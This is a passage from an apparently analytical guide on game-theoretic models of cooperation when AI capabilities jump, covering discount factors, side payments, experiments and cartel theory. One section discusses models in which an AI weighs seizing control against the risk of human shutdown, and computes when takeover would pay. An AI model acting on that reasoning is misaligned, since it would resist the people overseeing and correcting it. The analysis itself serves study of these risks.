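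If a player's payoff depends on one such task, like breaking into a particular rival's network, a step models the jump reasonably well even when general progress is steady. A ramp is better when the payoff depends on a broad mix of work, like the output of a software company.

Contests can turn a small lead into a large difference in outcome without any such obstacle. Economists often write A's chance of beating B as

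a^m / (a^m + b^m),

where a and b are the two sides' capabilities and m measures how decisive a lead is. With m = 1, a 20% lead gives A a 55% chance of winning. With m = 10 it gives 86%. In Powell's model of a rising and a declining state, with patient players and a combined cost of fighting of 0.1, a shift in the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55 in one round does not force a war, but a shift to 0.86 does. The modeller therefore needs a value for m as well as for the lead, and measures of AI progress supply only the lead, at best.

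### Converting months into rounds

If capability doubles every D months and the other players make a decision every Δ months, it grows in each round by a factor of

2^(Δ/D).

The table works this out for doubling times of 3.6 months, 4.3 months (131 days, the figure in METR's January revision for the period since 2023), and 7 months (METR's older estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*).

| Time between decisions | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.3 months | D = 7 months |
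|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Month | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Quarter | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| Half-year | 3.17 | 2.63 | 1.81 |
| Year | 10.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 |

The same progress can be a jump for one player and a ramp for another in a single game, depending on how often each reviews AI. At the fastest of these rates, a regulator that reviews AI once a year faces a roughly tenfold jump each time. A rival that reviews it monthly sees growth of about a fifth per round and needs 12 rounds to see the same change. Counted in doublings, the rival's path is a ramp with N = 12.

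Changing the length of a round also changes δ. A player who gives next year a weight of 0.55 gives next month a weight of 0.55^(1/12), or about 0.95. Suppose T has risen to 6, so that the critical discount factor is 0.6. The agreement fails if players respond to cheating once a year, but holds if equally patient players respond once a month, because a cheater then collects T for one month instead of twelve. A modeller who shortens the rounds but leaves δ at 0.55 misses this advantage of frequent review.

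Frequent review can break a rise in capability into smaller steps only if developers also release models frequently. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart. Their estimated time horizons were about 5 and 12 hours, an increase by a factor of 2.4, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would imply a factor of 1.6. An outside party checking every week would have seen no change for ten weeks and then the whole increase at once. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies anything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to an increase by a factor of about 13.

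### From capability to payoffs

None of these measures is a payoff. A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean that a player gains ten times as much by breaking an agreement, and if all its payoffs did grow tenfold, the critical discount factor would not change. The horizon also does not measure how much real work an AI model can take over. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that the humans it times lack the background knowledge of an established employee. It finds similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, so growth rates are safer to use in a game model than levels.

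Records of real work suggest a longer doubling time for the slow end of the range. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which implies that the task length they could handle at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth was far slower at 80% success, the level that matters for leaving an agent unsupervised. A doubling time of seven months is a reasonable slow case for research that people check, but it may be too short for unchecked work.

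The modeller then needs to know how much a payoff changes when capability doubles, which no benchmark provides. If this change, b, applies to player 1's T, which starts at 5, then T is 5 + bk after k doublings. In the running example with δ = 0.55, player 1's critical discount factor rises above δ once T exceeds 5.44. The table shows when that happens for assumed values of b, if the players review the agreement once a year and treat each new value of T as permanent.

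| Rise in T per doubling (b) | D = 3.6 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 years (third review) | 5.2 years (sixth review) |
| 0.1 | 1.3 years (second review) | 2.6 years (third review) |
| 0.3 | 5 months (first review) | 10 months (first review) |

With b at 0.3 and the faster doubling time, T reaches 6 at the first yearly review, so the step from 5 to 6 in the earlier specification corresponds to one corner of the table. In the opposite corner, the agreement lasts five years longer. Better data on the pace of AI would help a modeller choose a column, but the choice of row depends on the particular agreement and what a cheater could do with the extra capability. If b can't be estimated precisely, the modeller should report the whole table or the lowest b at which the agreement fails within the period of interest.

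A payoff that depends on a single decisive task needs different treatment, because T stays constant until capability reaches an unknown threshold. AISI's wrong forecast for Zero Energy shows that even a test's builders can misjudge that threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten doublings. With D at 3.6 months, capability covers 0.28 doublings in a month and 3.3 in a year, so the jump probability q for the first round is 2.8% with monthly rounds and 33% with yearly ones. With D at 7 months, the figures are 1.4% and 17%. q rises with each round that passes without a jump, because the range where the threshold could lie shrinks. The size of the jump is still an assumption and needs its own range.

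## Testing cooperation after a jump that nobody expected

The simplest case to test is a single unexpected jump, after which all players treat the new payoffs as permanent. Earlier cooperation, however long it lasted, gives no protection in this test, because a player deciding whether to cheat compares only its future payoffs. A jump that players see coming needs a different calculation, because they may change their behaviour before it happens.

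### One condition for each player

Under grim trigger, cheating brings T once and P ever after, a discounted average of (1 − δ)T + δP per round. A player therefore keeps the agreement if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

This is the familiar threshold, δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), rearranged to show how far a player falls short. The modeller writes it for each player, using that player's δ and the payoffs before and after the jump. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) starts from the same condition for players who differ in temptation and patience.

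Cooperation ends if either player's condition fails. Each condition assumes that the other player cooperates, so a player whose own condition holds still does better to defect if the other will defect.

Suppose that only one player, the strong player, gains capability, and that its T rises from 5 to 9. Its critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to (9 − 3) / (9 − 1) = 0.75. At δ = 0.7, cheating is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4 per round to the strong player and cooperating is worth 3, so the agreement fails. The weak player would have kept the agreement, because its critical discount factor is still 0.5.

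A much smaller rise in P harms cooperation almost as much. As before, raising P from 1 to 2 lifts the strong player's critical discount factor to two thirds. If P rises to 3, the critical discount factor is (5 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 1, and no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation. The strong player then gets 3 per round with or without the other's cooperation, so it loses nothing when punished and does better by defecting to get 5 before the punishment starts.

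A rise in R for only one player lowers that player's threshold but doesn't make the agreement easier to sustain. With an R of 4, the strong player's threshold is only 0.25, but the agreement still needs a δ of 0.5 because the weak player's condition has not changed.

### How hard the weak player can punish

The results for P assume that the weak player can do nothing worse to the strong one than defect. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma but may not be in the situation the model represents. *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) studies firms that sell the same product at different costs and secretly agree to keep the price high. Economists had generally thought that a low-cost firm is hard to hold to such a deal, because it still makes a profit if the deal collapses and the price falls to its rival's cost. That profit gives it a high P.

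Miklós-Thal shows that the rival can credibly punish more harshly by cutting its price to the low-cost firm's cost. The low-cost firm then serves the whole market at zero profit, and the rival loses nothing because it sells nothing. With this punishment, the critical discount factor for two firms is 0.5, the same as for firms with equal costs, provided the agreed price is no higher than the one the low-cost firm would choose as a monopolist. Agreements that are efficient for both firms need a higher δ.

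Miklós-Thal acknowledges a weakness in the punishment, which is that the rival posts a price at which it would lose money on any sale. She offers variants that limit the problem, such as one in which the rival charges this price only at the start of the punishment and the firms then return to the agreement. A modeller should therefore ask what the weak side could do at a tolerable loss before recording a rise in P.

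A temporary punishment that was long enough to deter cheating before the jump may be too short after it. At δ = 0.8, a player with a T of 5 gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter it. With a T of 9, the gain is 6 and the shortest sufficient punishment is seven rounds, according to the formula that Parilina and colleagues derive. Grim trigger would still sustain cooperation at this δ, but a two-round punishment would not.

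### Paying the strong player to stay

When the old terms fail, the players may find new ones. Take the case with a T of 9 and let the weak player pay the strong one an amount x at the end of each round in which both cooperated. The strong player now gets 3 + x from cooperating and stays if

3 + x ≥ 9(1 − δ) + δ, or x ≥ 6 − 8δ.

The weak player gets 3 − x and stays if

3 − x ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or x ≤ 4δ − 2.

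At δ = 0.7, any payment x from 0.4 to 0.8 satisfies both conditions. The lower limit equals the 0.4 by which the strong player fell short. Some payment works whenever 6 − 8δ ≤ 4δ − 2, that is, when δ is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.6, the strong player would need at least 1.2 and the weak player would pay at most 0.4, so no payment works.

The weak player could also cooperate, collect its 3 and then refuse to pay. If refusal ends the agreement, it gets 3 in the current round and 1 in each later round, an average of 3 − 2δ. It prefers to pay if x ≤ 2δ, which is 1.4 at δ = 0.7. This limit is never below 4δ − 2, so a weak player who would not cheat outright would not withhold the payment either. After paying, it keeps between 2.2 and 2.6 per round, well above the 1 it gets without an agreement.

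A shortcut avoids solving for x. Goldlücke and Kranz (2013), in *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, prove that when two equally patient players can pay each other, only the sum of their conditions matters. If the sum holds, some payment satisfies both. For mutual cooperation with players A and B, this gives

δ ≥ (T_A + T_B − R_A − R_B) / (T_A + T_B − P_A − P_B).

When T is 9 on one side, the formula gives (14 − 6) / (14 − 2), which is again two thirds. The table lists the formula's results for the other jumps.

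| Strong player's payoff | Lowest δ without payments | Lowest δ with payments |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T from 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| P from 1 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| P from 1 to 3 | None below 1 | 0.67 |
| R from 3 to 4 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

Payments make the biggest difference when P rises to 3. The agreement then fails without them, however patient the players are, but a δ of 0.7 is enough to sustain it if the weak player pays between 0.6 and 0.8 per round. The weak player can offer to share a surplus because cooperation still produces 6 in total, compared with 4 if it breaks down. If P rose to 5, the two totals would be equal and there would be no surplus to share.

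When R rises, the strong player pays the weak one instead. At δ = 0.4 the weak player is too tempted to cheat, but the strong player can prevent this, without ending up worse off, by giving it between 0.4 and 0.6 of its extra gain per round. The players can then sustain an agreement that they could not sustain before the jump.

Goldluecke and Kranz (2010), in *Infinitely Repeated Games with Public Monitoring and Monetary Transfers*, prove the summed condition for any number of players. Suppose three players each have a T of 5, an R of 3 and a P of 1, and one player's T jumps to 9. With payments, cooperation then requires a δ of at least (19 − 9) / (19 − 3) = 0.625. This minimum is lower than with two players because two weak players can share the payments that keep the strong one cooperating.

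The shortcut requires the players to be equally patient. If the strong player's δ is 0.7 and the weak player's is 0.55, the strong player needs a payment of at least 0.4, but the weak player would pay at most 0.2. Full cooperation may not be the best the players can do. *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Fong and Surti, 2009) finds that when patience differs enough, the best arrangements combine partial cooperation with repeated payments from the impatient player to the patient one.

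Payments can also replace part of the punishment. In real cartels cited by Goldlücke and Kranz, a firm that broke the agreement had to buy a set quantity from a competitor or hand over a valuable customer. The injured side gains from such a fine and so has no reason to waive it, whereas it might well agree to call off a price war that hurts everyone. With T = 9, δ = 0.7 and x = 0.6, a fine of 5.4 at the end of the round removes the profit from cheating. The strong player would rather pay up to about 6.1 than lose the agreement, so a fine between these amounts would work. If it refuses to pay, a real punishment still has to follow, and players might be tempted to renegotiate that. The punishment need not be permanent. In this example, one round of mutual defection followed by the same fine is enough.

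### When steady cooperation is the wrong agreement to save

When T is 9, the two players also get more in total if the strong one defects and the weak one cooperates (9 + 0 = 9) than if both cooperate (6). They could let the strong player take 9 every round and pay the weak player y. The weak player accepts if y is at least 1, which is what it would get by defecting, and the strong player keeps paying as long as y ≤ 8δ. Both conditions can be met at any δ of 0.125 or more. At δ = 0.6, where no payment could sustain mutual cooperation, a y of 4 leaves the strong player with 5 and the weak one with 4, and both are better off than before the jump.

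The strong and weak players can do well even without money. If they take turns exploiting each other at δ = 0.6, and the weak player goes first, the strong player averages about 3.4 per round and the weak one about 3.1. Neither wants to break the pattern, because each would get 1 per round from then on.

Miklós-Thal finds the same thing among firms. With side payments, unequal costs generally make an agreement easier to sustain, because the low-cost firm can produce everything and pay its rival to stay idle. If the low-cost firm earns 8 per unit at its monopoly price and the rival would earn 4, her conditions give a critical discount factor of one third, below the 0.5 for equal firms. Real cartels have used such payments, including Florida dairies that paid one another not to bid on school milk contracts.

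A critical discount factor of 0.75 therefore means only that the old agreement fails. Whether a better one is available depends on where the strong player's extra 4 comes from. If it is new output, as when a cheaper producer takes over a market, the players can share it. If the strong player has instead become better at taking from the weak one, the weak player's payoff S falls as T rises. With S at −4, exploitation would yield only 5 in total, leaving the players less to share than mutual cooperation does.

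### How unequal players behave

People cooperate less when their payoffs are unequal, even if the inequality leaves the critical discount factor unchanged. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007), 54 students played 40 rounds in fixed pairs. In some pairs both players had payoffs of 12, 8, 4 and 0, in others both had 18, 12, 6 and 0, and in the unequal pairs one player had each set. The critical discount factor is 0.5 for every player, because multiplying all four payoffs by 1.5 does not change it. Players cooperated 70% of the time in the pairs with low payoffs, 59% in the pairs with high payoffs and 39% in the unequal pairs.

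Unequal pairs also had trouble settling into cooperation. In only one of nine did both players cooperate for more than 20 rounds in a row, compared with seven and four of nine in the equal groups. The player with lower payoffs broke off cooperation in nine of the eleven cases. Both players could have averaged 9 if the disadvantaged one had defected every fourth round while the other always cooperated, but no pair found this pattern. With nine pairs per group, the exact percentages are uncertain. The players also knew which round was the last, so strict theory predicts no cooperation in any group.

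The earlier experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review mostly also suggest that unequal payoffs reduce cooperation. When Sheposh and Gallo tripled one player's payoffs in a 50-round game, players cooperated 31% of the time, compared with 39% in the equal game. The disadvantaged players cooperated 25% of the time and the advantaged ones 37%. Talley found that telling players about each other's payoffs raised cooperation in equal games and lowered it in unequal ones. Schellenberg, however, found no significant difference between equal and unequal games when real players faced each other.

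These results are a problem for the payment of x, because when T rises to 9 the incentives require the weak player to pay the strong one, but people in the weaker position often defect to narrow the gap. A modeller who expects human players should probably treat the range from 0.4 to 0.8 as the feasible payments, not as a prediction of what players will agree on. Having the weak player move first may help. *Asymmetric Payoffs in Simultaneous and Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2006) found that inequality reduced cooperation when players moved at the same time. When they moved in turn, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player went first.

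Inequality reduces cooperation less when the player with more resources is also more productive. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 550 people played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. Each round, the pair received 48 tokens in total, and each player chose how many of their own to put into a common project. The project multiplied each contribution by that player's productivity, which averaged 1.6 across the pair, and split the proceeds evenly. Pairs contributed about 70% of their tokens when the players were equal, when they differed only in productivity, and when the more productive player received 36 tokens and the other 12. Contributions fell to about 55% when the less productive player received the 36.

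The incentive test predicts that drop. Suppose the productivities are 1.3 and 1.9. If the less productive player has 36 tokens and both contribute everything, each gets (1.3 × 36 + 1.9 × 12) / 2 = 34.8. The richer player can keep 36 by contributing nothing, so no punishment can make it contribute everything, just as in the case where P rises to 3. If the more productive player has the 36 tokens instead, each gets 42 and full cooperation is possible.

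*Social dilemmas among unequals*, an earlier study by Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, reached a similar result. According to Nature Asia, it found that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that some inequality in resources can be necessary for cooperation when people differ in productivity. This pattern depends on the kind of project. In a second set of games with 554 people, Wang and colleagues paid a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold. Unequal resources then lowered the total payoff even when the more productive player had more, possibly because players disagreed about what share each should give.

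The players in these experiments were all unequal from the first round, so the results don't show how a jump partway through a partnership would affect cooperation. Cooperation could survive such a jump more easily than it survives inequality from the start, because the players already trust each other, or less easily, because the weaker player remembers better terms.

### Whether trade restrains a much stronger party

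A common argument for optimism is that even a party that is better at everything gains from trade. Suppose that in one round the strong party can make 100 designs or 100 parts, and the weak party can make 1 design or 4 parts. The weak party makes 4 parts and sells them for 2 designs, twice what it could have designed itself. The strong party would have given up 4 designs to make those parts, so it gains 2. Both parties would lose something if the trade ended, so ending it could serve as a punishment.

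But that gain is only 2% of the strong party's output, and it does not grow as the strong party becomes more capable, because the weak party's capacity limits it. If the strong party becomes ten times as productive at both tasks, it still gives up one design for each part it makes, so it still gains 2 designs, which are now 0.2% of its output. A small risk or nuisance from dealing with the weak party could outweigh that gain.

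The strong party may also prefer to take what the weak one has. Suppose it could make 10 designs per round with the weak party's land and energy, while trade brings it 2. Seizing them would gain it 8 more designs per round than trading, a discounted total of 8 / 0.05 = 160 at δ = 0.95. Trade alone is enough reason not to seize them only if the strong party would lose more than 160 designs by doing so. If its productivity rose tenfold and trade still brought it 2, that threshold would rise to 98 / 0.05 = 1,960.

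A sudden capability jump is likely to reduce what the stronger side would lose by seizing resources. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies to AI a bargaining model in which both sides can prefer a deal to war because fighting destroys resources. He limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, on the grounds that the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power becomes extreme. A deal may still be possible when one side is far stronger, but the weaker side can expect to keep little more than the stronger side would lose by taking the rest.

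*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) expresses the objection as a formula. An AI earns a reward each round, and humans have some probability of permanently shutting it down in each round. The AI can end that risk by seizing control, but doing so subtracts a one-off amount from its reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per round, seizing control leaves the AI better off if that amount is less than about 49 rounds' worth of reward.

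The AI in Saklakov's model gains nothing from trade, but such gains are easy to add. Suppose seizing control ended the trade but carried no other penalty. With a 1% chance of shutdown per round, human partners would have to raise the AI's reward by 97% to keep it cooperating. With a 0.1% chance, they would have to raise it by only 9%. Trade therefore restrains a strong party much better when the weak one poses little threat to it. Saklakov also assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If half of all attempts failed and a failure ended the AI's rewards, the AI would do better not to try at a 1% chance of shutdown, even without trade or any other penalty for trying.

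Replacement can end cooperation without the fight that seizure requires. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* points out that people choose partners partly for their resources and productivity, so a newly capable player may leave for a better partner. In the repeated game, the option of replacing a partner raises P. If the strong player could get 2.8 per round from a substitute, whether a new partner or a machine that does the same work, its critical discount factor would be (5 − 3) / (5 − 2.8) = 0.91. The modeller should therefore set P to what the strong player would get from its best alternative after the agreement ends, and recompute it when a jump makes new alternatives possible.

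## Testing cooperation before a jump that players expect

If players expect a jump, cooperation can end before any payoff changes. A player who expects everyone to defect after the jump has little to lose by defecting just before it. The modeller therefore solves the game backwards, starting with the equilibria that are possible after the jump. The next step is to check whether each player would cooperate in the last round before the jump, then in the round before that, and so on. A player who expects to fall behind might also attack first, which calls for a bargaining model.

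In every round, a player makes the same comparison between the immediate gain from cheating and the later loss. The gain is T − R, which is 2 in the running example. The loss is how much less the player would get from the next round on after a breach than with the agreement intact. Cooperation holds if that loss, multiplied by δ, is at least 2.

### A jump on a known date

Suppose players know that the jump will come in round 21 and that permanent defection is the only equilibrium afterwards. Defecting in round 20 then brings no additional punishment, so players defect in that round too. By backward induction, they defect in every earlier round as well, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. This result holds however patient the players are and however late the jump comes.

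The argument fails if the players have more than one equilibrium to choose from after the jump, because they can then reward past cooperation with the better one. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, used this to prove a folk theorem for games with a known last round, provided each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only one.

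Suppose that after 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma the players meet once more to decide whether to share data. Each gets 4 if both share and 1 if both withhold, and neither player gains by switching alone from either outcome. They agree to share if nobody has cheated and to withhold otherwise. A player who cheats in round 20 gains 2 but loses 3δ at the meeting. The loss is 2.7 at δ = 0.9, which is enough to deter cheating, but only 1.8 at δ = 0.6, which is not. With two such meetings, the loss at δ = 0.6 rises to 1.8 + 1.08 = 2.88, and the players can cooperate in all 20 rounds.

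*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) uses the same stacking of small threats in a more general proof. It treats any repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game" of unspecified form, which suits a jump on a known date. The result depends on how much each player stands to lose in the end-game. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) refined the original condition. It is enough for one player to have two different equilibrium payoffs at the start, if the others can use them to control that player's conduct, use that conduct to reward or punish a second player, and so on through the group.

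A modeller can easily miss a second equilibrium. After the earlier jump in the strong player's T from 5 to 9, with δ at 0.6, the players can no longer cooperate steadily, but they can still take turns exploiting each other. If the weak player exploits first, turn-taking is worth 5.9 more than permanent defection to the strong player and 5.3 more to the weak one. If cheating in round 20 leads to permanent defection, the players lose these gains, which are worth 3.6 and 3.2 when discounted by one round. Both losses exceed the gain of 2 from cheating, so the players can cooperate through round 20 and take turns from round 21. A modeller who recorded only that cooperation fails after the jump would wrongly conclude that it also fails in the 20 rounds before. As with grim trigger, the threat of permanent defection does not deter cheating if the players expect to forgive a breach.

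Unravelling is also a worst case for real players. In the experiment by Beckenkamp and colleagues, students often cooperated even though they knew which round was the last. Theorists have explained such behaviour by assuming that players accept slightly less than the best possible payoff, or that each suspects the other of being irrational. Benoît and Krishna show that a little doubt of this kind near the end of a long game is enough to support cooperation throughout it.

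### A jump that could come in any round

Players may expect a jump without knowing its date. Let q be the probability that it happens before the next round, and suppose again that only defection is possible afterwards. Until the jump, cooperation gives each player 2 more per round than mutual defection. The next round's 2 counts only if the jump has not yet happened, so its weight is δ(1 − q) instead of δ. Cooperating is therefore worth

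2 / (1 − δ(1 − q))

more than mutual defection. Cheating is worth 4 more, once. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which gives

δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5.

With other payoffs, (T − R) / (T − P) replaces 0.5. The table shows the highest q at which steady cooperation is an equilibrium.

| δ | Highest q | Average wait for the jump at that q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.25 rounds |
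| 0.75 | 0.33 | 3 rounds |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 6 rounds |
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 11 rounds |

Patient players can keep cooperating even if they expect the jump within two or three rounds, as long as they don't know exactly when it will come. Cooperation unravels at any δ if the jump is certain to come in round 21, but it is an equilibrium even at δ = 0.55 if the jump comes with probability 0.05 per round, an average wait of 20 rounds.

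The payoffs after the jump drop out of the condition as long as they don't depend on what the players did before it. If some agreement can survive the jump, they matter. Let G be the total amount by which that agreement beats punishment, counted from the first round after the jump. The condition becomes

δ(1 − q) + δqG / 4 ≥ 0.5.

At G = 0, this is the condition above. At G = 2 and δ = 0.6, the highest q that allows cooperation doubles from 0.17 to 0.33. At G = 4, q cancels out and the players need only the usual δ of 0.5. Above 4, expecting the jump makes cooperation easier to sustain, because the players are protecting something more valuable than their present agreement. The example with a T of 9 is such a case, since turn-taking is worth at least 5.3 more to each player than permanent defection.

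A constant q also leaves out the danger that cooperation can fail because players expect the risk to rise. In an example from Benoît and Krishna, cooperation unravels even though the game has no last round. The discount factor, which they note can stand for the probability that the game continues, starts near 1 and declines towards 0.5. Each player's payoff is 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 5, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.6. The players know that theirs will eventually fall below 0.6 for good, so they defect from the first round, however patient they are at the start. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4, cooperation needs a discount factor of only 0.5. The discount factor never falls below that, so sufficiently patient players can cooperate.

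The earlier estimate of q from an unknown capability threshold has the same problem. If the threshold lies somewhere in the next ten doublings and each takes 3.6 months, the jump must come within 36 months. q reaches 100% in the last month, so nobody cooperates in month 36, and cooperation unravels back to month 1. If players instead believe there is a 10% chance that no threshold exists, q never exceeds 20%. That is well below the limit of 47% for a monthly δ of 0.95, so cooperation is an equilibrium in every month before the jump. This small change in beliefs reverses the result, so the modeller should state what players believe about the latest possible date of the jump as well as about the next round.

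### A temporary rise in stakes

A jump can threaten cooperation without changing the long-run game at all. Suppose all payoffs are m times their usual size for one round and then return to normal. Cheating in that round gains 2m. The punishment takes place at normal stakes, and costs 2δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation survives if

m ≤ δ / (1 − δ),

which is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 1.5 at δ = 0.6. Unlike a permanent rise in all payoffs, a temporary one increases the temptation without increasing the punishment. An advantage that rivals will copy within a round may therefore be more dangerous to an agreement than a lasting one of the same size.

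*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984 working paper, published in 1986) applies this reasoning to cartels. In the main model, identical firms sell the same product and secretly collude to keep the price high. Demand varies randomly each period, and the firms see it before setting prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, which is worth more in a boom. The punishment is the loss of future cartel profits, which depends on average demand and so is no larger in a boom. Above some level of demand, the gain from undercutting the monopoly price exceeds the punishment.

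The firms can keep the cartel going at that point by lowering the agreed price until undercutting it no longer pays. In the model, each firm's profit stays constant once demand passes the critical level, and the price falls as demand rises further. No firm cheats, so the firms never punish each other.

The same remedy works in the running example if the players can cooperate on some of their dealings and compete on the rest. Let m be 3 and δ be 0.6. Full cooperation would give each player 9 and mutual defection 3, but a player who cheated would gain 6 and lose only 3. If they cooperate on half of their dealings, each gets 6, and cheating is no longer worthwhile because it gains only 3. In general, they can cooperate on a share of 1.5 / m of their dealings. However large m becomes, each player still gets 3 more in that round than under mutual defection.

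Players who can only cooperate fully or not at all do worse than players who can also cooperate partially. Rotemberg and Saloner show that a cartel that must choose between the monopoly price and open competition will compete in booms. This lowers average profits, so the firms have less to lose from a breakdown and can sustain the monopoly price in fewer periods than if they could also set prices in between. In an AI agreement, partial cooperation might mean temporarily reducing, by agreement, what the parties must do. A modeller can represent this only by giving the players more than two actions.

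If high-stakes rounds recur, a player who cheats in one also loses the benefits of cooperating in later ones. With a 20% chance of high stakes in each round, the limit on m at δ = 0.6 rises from 1.5 to 1.7. At δ = 0.9 there is no limit, because the expected loss in later high-stakes rounds always outweighs the gain from cheating in the current one.

Rotemberg and Saloner construct a case in which higher demand makes cheating less attractive, with firms choosing quantities instead of prices. The modeller should therefore compute the gain from cheating after the jump instead of assuming that it grows with the stakes.

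The evidence from industry is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found that real cement prices in the United States grew 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more slowly for each extra percentage point of economic growth. They also cite Bresnahan, who found that pricing in the car industry fitted competition in the boom year of 1955 but collusion in 1954 and 1956. However, according to the literature review in Rojas's *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, Ellison later found that evidence from an 1880s railway cartel better supported a rival theory, in which price wars follow unexpectedly low demand because firms mistake it for secret cheating. Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi also found little support for the boom theory as an explanation of why shops cut prices when demand peaks.

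### How long the high stakes last

Most changes in capability last longer than one round. Let ρ (rho) be the chance that the high stakes continue for another round, and suppose that once they end they don't return. Cheating in a high-stakes round now also costs the player some high-stakes cooperation, and the limit on m becomes

m ≤ δ(1 − ρ) / ((1 − δ)(1 − 2δρ)).

If δρ is 0.5 or more, cooperation survives any m.

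| Chance that high stakes continue (ρ) | Highest m at δ = 0.6 | Highest m at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | No limit |

The limit disappears at δρ = 0.5, which is the earlier condition for a jump of unknown date with ρ in place of 1 − q. The high-stakes rounds are then valuable enough on their own to sustain the agreement, even if the players expect no payoff after them.

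*Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) models markets that alternate at random between fast and slow growth. If fast growth tends to follow fast growth, the highest prices a cartel can sustain are at least as high in booms as in recessions. If fast growth tends to give way to slow growth, the relationship reverses, as in the model with brief booms. The paper also finds that prices swing more when firms expect booms to be shorter and recessions longer. *Endogenous Firm Competition and Cyclicality of Markups* (2018) explains that firms want to cheat at the peak when they expect demand to fall, so the expected change in demand matters more than its level.

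For a capability jump, then, whether players expect the stakes to rise or fall can matter as much as the size of the jump. Cooperation is hardest to sustain when the stakes are high and players expect them to fall. Testing only a permanent step would miss this, so modellers should also run the switching path described earlier with several probabilities of reversal.

### When the weight on the future fluctuates

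News of a coming jump can change how much players care about the future even if no payoff has changed, for example by making them doubt that their partnership will last. *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2007) studies a cartel whose discount factor, δ, takes a new random value each period, which the firms learn before they set prices. Dal Bó found that cooperation depends on how much δ varies as well as on its average. At the same average, more variation lowers the cartel's prices and profits.

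Suppose δ is 0.3 or 0.9 with equal probability in each round of the running example. If δ were constant at its average of 0.6, the players could always cooperate. When δ varies, permanent cooperation from the next round on is worth 5 more than permanent defection. In a round with δ = 0.3, that difference is discounted to 1.5, less than the gain of 2 from cheating, so the players cannot sustain full cooperation in those rounds. If partial cooperation is possible, they can sustain at most 60% cooperation in those rounds and full cooperation when δ is 0.9. They then obtain 80% of the possible gains on average.

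Part of the loss arises because less cooperation in bad rounds makes the future less valuable, which limits cooperation in the present. Rounds with an unusually high δ produce no matching gain, because cooperation can't rise above 100%.

Dal Bó shows that two firms cannot collude if the average δ is below 0.5, even in periods when δ is high. If the average is at least 1 minus the lowest possible δ, they can always charge the monopoly price. Between these levels, they charge it only when δ is high enough and otherwise charge less. In the example, full cooperation in every round would therefore need an average δ of at least 0.7.

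A run of high values complicates the analysis less for δ than for demand. High demand now weakens a cartel and high demand later strengthens it, whereas a high δ strengthens it in either period. Dal Bó warns, however, that his results assume independent draws and may not hold for every random process.

### People and pricing algorithms in booms

Rojas tested the boom theory in the laboratory with 288 students, paired for 33 rounds. In each round demand was high with probability 0.2, medium with 0.6 and low with 0.2. In one treatment, players saw the payoffs for the round before choosing between a cooperative and a competitive output. With high demand, both got 26 if they cooperated and 12.5 if they competed, and a player who cheated a cooperator got 43. Cheating therefore gained 17, more than the punishment, which Rojas valued at 15.96 using a δ of 0.75. In theory, cooperation would fail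 when demand was high and could survive otherwise.

Both players cooperated 42% of the time when demand was high, 52% when it was medium and 57% when it was low. For other pairs, whose payoffs meant cooperation could be an equilibrium in all three states, the figures were 65%, 70% and 76%. Cooperation fell as demand rose in both groups, but the drop from medium to high demand was twice as large in the first group, where theory predicted a breakdown.

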